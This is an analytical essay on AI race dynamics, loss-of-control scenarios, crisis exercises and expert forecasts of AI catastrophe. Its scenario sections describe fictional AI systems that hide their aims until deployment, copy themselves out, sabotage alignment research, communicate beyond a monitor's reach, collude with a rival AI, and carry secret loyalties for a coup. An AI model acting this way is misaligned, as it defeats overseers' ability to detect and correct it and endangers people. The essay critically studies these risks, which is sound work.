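Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams may discover that they are nearly level, and a small cut in safety could then decide the race. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the leader take every precaution. Halving e reduces the 42% chance of disaster to 23%.

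Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

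The danger of knowledge also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a lead of 0.5 can mean anything from a nearly even chance of winning to near certainty, depending on how decisive small leads are. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise it mostly helps, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. The paper cites Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

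They also allowed for the loser causing a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues had ruled out, and found that this makes the race more dangerous. This assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a company that comes second will probably still release its system. Perhaps the most generous assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a team can remove all the danger by being careful enough. Nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence, so even a team with a huge lead might face a serious risk.

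### Disagreement, copying and hidden breaches

Real rivals don't agree on the value of r, as Conitzer's players do. He reports that most people at an October 2026 meeting on recursive self-improvement would put it well above 3/2. But the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the country must accept imperfect alignment because moving too slowly is the bigger risk.

Suppose A believes r is 3/2, B believes it is 3/4, and a second builder adds no danger. B will build whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it builds too, expecting to lose 1/2 instead of 3/2. Assurances from A would not change B's decision. The problem gets worse with more players. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that building is worthwhile, there is a 65% chance that at least one builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum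 and Dung, 2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal ability can have a similar effect. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that is well ahead may pause because it can probably still win, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races. When the states are level, both are most tempted to race. Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and that surveys and expert statements show this belief becoming more pessimistic. But most of the opinions they cite come from researchers and the public, who don't decide whether to race.

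The benefits of building may not all go to the builder. Conitzer sets the value of a rival's success at zero and notes that another figure would not affect his argument. That is true if a rival's success is worth the same to a player whether or not the player also builds, but it may not be if the player can copy the rival. Suppose copying brings half the benefit of building, r is ¾, and the risks from each builder are added together. A player whose rival builds gets −¼ by holding off and −½ by building, so it does better to hold off. The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the likely result is one builder and one copier.

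Copying is common in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. More recently, Anthropic described how three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy from Claude's answers. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in chip-printing machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that are much harder to copy.

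A player might instead expect a rival's success to be worse than nothing, because the rival could then dominate it. If this domination lowers its payoff by a further 1, a player in the Stag Hunt with r at 3/2 has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold off before doing the same, up from 67%. The value of a lead therefore affects how much trust an agreement needs.

Trust is also harder to maintain if a rival can break its word secretly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the disaster risk from going further equals the percentage growth in profit that a firm could expect if its rival stood still. A firm can safely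 stop at that point because its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

If each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind for a while, so each would prefer to stop second. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, even when neither is a fanatic.

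Faster detection doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which suggests that detection will be slow. Fudenberg and Koh also treat a disaster as only the end of the firms' profits, so even with perfect information, the firms could choose to stop much too late for everyone else.

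### Whether there is a race

All these models assume that the rivals want to build. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing towards AGI but China is not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy aims to spread AI through its industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project.

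American companies have also had reasons to exaggerate the competition from China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, later warned that passing it would let China take the lead.

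Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that talk of a race could start one. Conitzer's tables show when it could. In the Stag Hunt with r at 3/2, a speech that lowers A's confidence in B from 70% to 60% is enough to make A build. B then has good reason to build too, and the speech will seem right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same speech changes nothing, because both players were going to build anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American government's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China.

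Others consider the rivalry real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. There is also some evidence of Chinese ambition. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited his plan as a reason why the United States should not stop alone.

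Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because the technology is dangerous, since a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, because in its model the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. But the leader in that model knows exactly how far ahead it is, and the runner-up never attacks it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let itself be overtaken without responding, or that the Trump administration would give up any of its lead for safety.

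Published plans and spending favour Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China is not racing now. This should only partly reassure American planners, because Chinese developers are some months behind and their government could change its mind faster than its rivals could confirm it. Both sides of the debate agree that American companies are also racing one another. If Washington became convinced that China was not racing, those companies would lose a favourite argument against regulation, but they would still be competing among themselves.

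## Scenarios and exercises in which control is lost

Game theory can explain why rivals might build a machine they all fear, but it does not describe what happens once the machine exists. For that, researchers write scenarios, and some put officials in a room and have them respond to an invented crisis. The disasters they imagine differ mainly in who ends up with power and how long the change takes:

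| Disaster | Who ends up with power | Rough time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | A single AI system | Months |
| Takeover after a race | Several AI systems that cooperate | A few years |
| Institutions chase what they can measure | Nobody in particular | Decades |
| States and firms stop needing people | Institutions that AI runs | Years to decades |
| Seizure of power | A few people who control AI | Days to years |
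| War to stop a rival's project | Perhaps nobody | Days to months |

RAND has described eight possible futures, classified by whom AGI would strengthen. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain from it. In "The Corked Bottle", a large malfunction leads the world to stop development, and nobody takes over.

### Takeover by one system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell the best-known story of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company leaves its new model, Sable, running overnight on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematics. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read, and works out that it could achieve more if nobody restrained it. It behaves well until the company puts it to work for customers. Then it copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control, raises money,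 and recruits people who don't know they are working for a machine. Eventually it arranges for the creation of a virus that gives cancer to much of the world's population. The survivors depend on AI to treat them and to do the work of those who died, so they keep building computers and robots until Sable no longer needs people.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would go this way. They think humanity would be in the position of someone playing chess against a far stronger program, who can be sure of losing but can't predict the program's moves.

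In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, everything people learned from earlier models stops working at once, with the first model powerful enough to win. Their critics mostly doubt that the change would be so sudden. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that if abilities grow in smaller steps, developers will have weaker systems to learn from and can use them to help oversee stronger ones.

Events so far look more gradual than that. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was serious, but it was also a public warning from systems too weak to take over anything. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, and resisting shutdown. But a machine that behaved well until it could take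 control would give no warning like the one in July.

### Takeover after a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, loses control of its AI systems. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

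OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. A weaker model, Agent-3, does most of the checking. Agent-4 passes on its thoughts as long lists of numbers instead of English, so neither Agent-3 nor the staff can follow them. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, it treats honesty as a nuisance and quietly does bad work on any alignment research that might expose it.

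The safety team partly finds out. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to the copies, which suggests they had been spending effort on sabotage. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a joint committee of company and government votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins over officials with excellent advice and makes a deal with China's leading AI at humanity's expense. The machines eventually kill everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* recounts.

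The Romanian broadcaster, following a report in *The Guardian*, also includes some reactions. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. Murray's point applies mostly to the last part of the story, in which machines transform the economy within months, and less to the earlier part, which takes place almost entirely inside one company's computers.

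Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario depends on a guess that developers would give up readable reasoning around the spring of 2027, because the alternative would have become more efficient. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, they say, people will find it much easier to notice bad intentions, and the story would be considerably more optimistic.

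Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* has dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers for 2025 with the real ones. They had expected models to score 85% on a well-known programming test by the middle of the year, and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Overall they judged that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026, with more data, they raised that to about 75%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also listed what the story and its underlying model implied for the end of 2026. Some of the milestones can now be compared with events:

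| In the scenario | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Late 2025: the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of the others | The leading American companies were 0–2 months apart, by the writers' own estimate |
| Mid-2026: China starts to merge its AI research into one national project | China had not done this |
| End of 2026: AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | Probably true at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right |
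| End of 2026: AI completes three-week coding tasks four times out of five | Well beyond what METR had measured |
| January 2027: a company withholds its best model as too dangerous | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 |

The remaining milestones are an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, one that outperforms the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence in December.

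METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled but would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI, so AI was multiplying it by 2/1.2, or roughly 1.7. In their November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario, and they now expect fully automated AI research in 2027.

Progress can be behind a forecast on benchmarks and ahead of it on research speed, because these are different measurements. But the finding on research speed depends on one quite uncertain estimate for one company. In the most aggressive of the group's own forecasts less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance. Either something remarkable happened in the autumn of 2026 or the model was poor, in which case its new predictions should be treated with caution too.

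All of this concerns the pace of the technology. OpenBrain's disaster also requires a model with hostile aims, a test that flags it without proving anything, and a committee that decides to continue anyway. A writer who predicts revenue correctly could still be wrong about all three. In the only real event that resembles the committee's vote, OpenAI made the opposite choice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests. That decision was easier, though, because the tests gave a clear result and the company had a replacement ready within weeks.

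### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on people's judgements, published the essay *What Failure Looks Like* in 2019. Its first half describes a loss of control that nobody intends. Companies and governments give AI systems measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported satisfaction with life. For a while the measures improve and so does life. Then the systems get better at improving the numbers than at producing what the numbers were meant to measure. Police forces discourage people from reporting crimes, and investors get richer on paper while losing any real say over what their companies do. People notice some of these failures and add new measures, which the systems learn to satisfy as well. After some decades the world is too complicated for anyone to tell what is going wrong, and humanity has lost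 its influence over where society is heading.

In the second half of the essay, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and a shock such as a war or natural disaster sets off many failures at once. That ending is closer to *AI 2027*.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the measurement problem would get so much worse. People have always employed agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and doctors. He saw nothing in the economics of these relationships to suggest that the damage grows without limit as the agent gets cleverer. This is a good objection, since the damage a bad lawyer can do is limited. But it is limited partly because equally clever lawyers work for the other side or sit as judges. Christiano's story would require the checkers to fail in the same way as the systems they check. Something like this happened on a small scale in Kenton's debate experiments,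 when a critic learned to win by writing longer replies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and companies have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and the companies that own it pay the taxes, that need disappears. Citizens can still vote and complain, but strikes no longer give them much leverage. The losses also reinforce one another. A firm with no employees can use its profits to lobby for rules that favor such firms, and a government that depends on taxing those profits has reason to agree. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

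Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil, many of which have been able to neglect their citizens because they didn't depend on taxing them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive citizens' loss of economic leverage, at least while the state still needs them as police, teachers and soldiers.

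The least convincing part of Kulveit's story is that the loss of control becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them, and institutions able to change the arrangement. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to leave these unused until they stopped working. This is more plausible for a country competing with others than for one on its own, because a country that takes decisions back from AI may fall behind those that don't.

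### Seizure of power by a few people

Dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection, because a leader with enough obedient machines would need few soldiers or officials.

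People could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state might replace staff and troops with AI systems that openly take orders from the leader. Someone at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped train. Or a small group might have sole access to the best system and use it to plan a coup, run cyberattacks and design weapons before anyone else had a comparable system.

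Successful alignment doesn't prevent a coup like this, and could make it easier. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to someone plotting a coup than one that might refuse or pursue aims of its own. The scenario also needs much less technical speculation than Sable's, because coups are common in history and their motives are familiar.

It is doubtful that the plotters could get far enough ahead. The leading companies are a few weeks or months apart, so most governments and rivals would have AI nearly as good, which they could use to detect and resist a plot. The plot would also require an army to give machines control of weapons without building in any loyalty to the law, and a secret loyalty to survive testing by people who were looking for one. These obstacles look solid today, but a fast intelligence explosion would weaken the first, because a two-month lead could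 then mean an enormous difference in ability.

### War to stop a rival's project

A country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance might attack before that happens. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips. Neither government acts on these proposals before the machines take over. For the scenario to end in war, one government would have to believe that its rival was close to success, that success would give a lasting advantage, and that an attack would work. The other would then have to retaliate.

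RAND tested how people reason about such beliefs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players advise the American president. The players receive intelligence reports that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

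Players' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, some of it too fast for the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that could destabilise relations with China. Players more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted to verify the claims about AGI, but the government had no quick way to do so.

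The belief in a lasting advantage is the most doubtful step in this scenario. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. An attack might also achieve little, because an enemy that loses its data centres can keep copies of its models and rebuild elsewhere. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a war, but Iraq then pursued its weapons programme in secret. Leaders who hold these beliefs could still start a war, even if the beliefs are wrong.

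### Catastrophe, disempowerment and extinction

People often speak of all these outcomes as "doom", though they differ in what is left afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent endings from disasters that humanity can recover from:

- **Extinction**: no living humans remain.
- **Irreversible collapse**: people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future.
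- **Permanent disempowerment**: people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost any real influence over the future and any means of getting it back.

A loss of control can be temporary. People might lose the ability to stop a group of AI agents for a month and then regain it, though the harm done in that month may be terrible. Disempowerment is a loss of control that nobody can reverse, and it can happen without anyone dying.

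Their method is to treat each arrow in a chain as a separate claim with its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a global disaster doesn't show that the survivors could never recover. They write the total probability of a permanent ending as

p = p_cat × (1 − Q) + p_other

Here p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-wide catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent endings if a catastrophe happens, and p_other is the probability of reaching a permanent ending without one. The source gives no figures, so the ones used here are invented. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of then avoiding all three endings is 95%, catastrophes contribute 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, to the total risk. A 3% chance of drifting into permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe brings the total to 4%. On those numbers, someone who worked only on preventing spectacular attacks would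 leave at least three-quarters of the risk unaddressed.

Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, studied it with an engineer and a mathematician and described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They set out to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

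The team looked at three ways AI might kill everyone. Nuclear weapons would probably fall short, because even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, enough to continue the species. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but enough of certain much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could organise their manufacture without anyone stopping it.

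Vermeer thinks an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding the plan, and keep operating after society had collapsed. He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

The requirement that extinction be an objective seems too strong. In *AI 2027* people die because they are in the way of construction, and a machine could kill as thoroughly to clear land as it could out of hatred. The study also covers only means that a small RAND team could analyse in advance, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use something nobody has thought of. Their prediction can't be tested, so it is weak support for their view, but it does limit what the study can rule out. Vermeer's most persuasive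 finding is probably that the machine would need to keep running without people. A system that still depends on human-run power stations and chip factories would destroy itself by killing their staff, so it has a reason to wait, which gives people time.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks this outcome into a chain of this kind and gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. It calls systems "advanced" if they can outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to gain power.

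| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
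| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual estimates can produce an increase this large. For example, raising each of the 40% figures to 60% would give 11.6%.

Soares objected that splitting a claim into many steps biases the answer downwards. People are reluctant to call anything 98% certain, so a long enough list makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI has already escaped its makers' intentions and done a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world would probably have weak safeguards and very capable machines, so a reader who pictures the present world instead will give too low a number. Finally, a list leaves out other routes to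 the same end. Carlsmith's list excludes coups and wars, for instance, because he asked only about machines seeking power.

The bias works in the other direction too. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that humanity has a 26% chance of keeping it. Soares has argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Which list is fair depends on whether the world has more barriers against disaster or more routes around them, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that question.

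Carlsmith's table still helps people locate a disagreement. Two people whose totals are 1% and 50% may find that they agree about the incentives to build advanced AI but disagree about how hard alignment is. They can then investigate that question, which they couldn't do if they had only compared gut feelings.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario could not happen without the first group's happening too. An invasion provides a reason for the break and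 so makes it easier to picture, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it.

The noise test, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* make its ending feel as if it follows, but each is another event that has to happen for the scenario to come true. If the story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of going as written, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues know this and present their scenario as one of many possible futures. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than they wrote.

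It would be a mistake to reject takeover in general because this one story is improbable. OpenBrain could still lose control if the committee voted 9–1 or never met. Refuting a detail rules out only the versions of the story that depend on it. Murray's point about inertia and the writers' own point about readable reasoning matter more because they would rule out many versions at once.

Concrete stories also let people notice when part of one is starting to come true. If frontier developers switch to models whose reasoning people can't read, everyone will be able to see that one of the main conditions of both *AI 2027* and the story of Sable has been met.

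### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulated AI crises. Girven, who works on them, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. Other groups run longer games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. In those sessions, races between players were destabilising, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Because a game's designers decide what effects racing has, the sessions are better evidence of how people behave in a race than of how dangerous a real race would be.

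The danger in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior security advisers for two hours, with no preparation.

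The players first learn that a cyberattack has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

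The first half was more instructive. Players wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks everywhere. A government can't mobilise against a country while asking for its closest cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could do more harm than the attack. This suggests that a war could start because a government mistakes an AI's attack for a rival's, even if no one has decided to stop a rival's AI project.

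RAND chose the culprit in advance, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is. Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines at risk, then realised that they didn't know which ones those were, whether anyone could switch them off, or what else would stop working. Companies own most of the systems, and some of those companies are abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to an order sent over a network. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

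They did find some measures worth taking regardless of who was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another RAND exercise, which led to similar proposals for biology, including better early warning of outbreaks. A government could justify most of these measures by the threat from ordinary hackers and diseases alone.

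## What researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster, so people ask AI researchers, who understand the technology, and forecasters with good records on other subjects. Their estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from less than half a percent to 70%.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would speed up all the other dangers and leave institutions too little time to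 adapt.

Seventeen people expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the strongest research systems for themselves. Selling such a system would help competitors, and the chips it runs on might be more useful for the company's own research. A second count, for which Claude classified the transcripts, was less one-sided. Of the 20 people with a clear view on whether companies would release these systems, half expected companies to withhold them and a fifth expected a release. One startup founder thought secrecy unlikely because AI companies need revenue to show their investors.

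Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a breakthrough. One company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out false. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. All of these claims could be true, so we can't tell from the split which side is right.

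We also can't infer from the interviews how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 participants had published on the subject, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Even if 20 of 25 randomly chosen researchers agreed with a claim, the share of all researchers who agree with it could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. A small sample is more useful for learning people's reasons. For example, 15 of the 25 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected that coming up with the ideas would be harder for machines.

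### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. Small differences in the questions had large effects:

| Question | Typical answer |
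|---|---|
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation? | 2116 |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 10% |

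The first two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because a job consists of tasks. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the researchers gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50% point 34 years away.

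As a group, researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher odds than those asked about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, because each researcher saw only one version of the question. But the group made the same kind of mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did about the invasion of Poland. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates who had first seen the odds of some other rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than other graduates did.

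Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an almost identical extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Two years of AI progress and slightly different wording may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who attends such an event.

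The typical researcher thought there was an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. But researchers' median estimate of the probability of explosive technological progress within two years of machines surpassing people was only 20%.

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three.

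### Forecasters against experts

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events a few months or years ahead. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists argued about long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

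By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-term predictions, on subjects from climate to AI. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

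Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the world will change slowly, but here that assumption led them to underestimate AI progress. Those who gave a low estimate of extinction risk mainly because advanced AI seemed far away now have a reason to raise it. This doesn't mean the group's estimate is eight times too low, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep control.

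*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel the institute has since started, in which computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about the details. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one the year after they made these forecasts.

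Question wording has caused trouble on this panel too. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that the question had asked what share of panellists would choose each description in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

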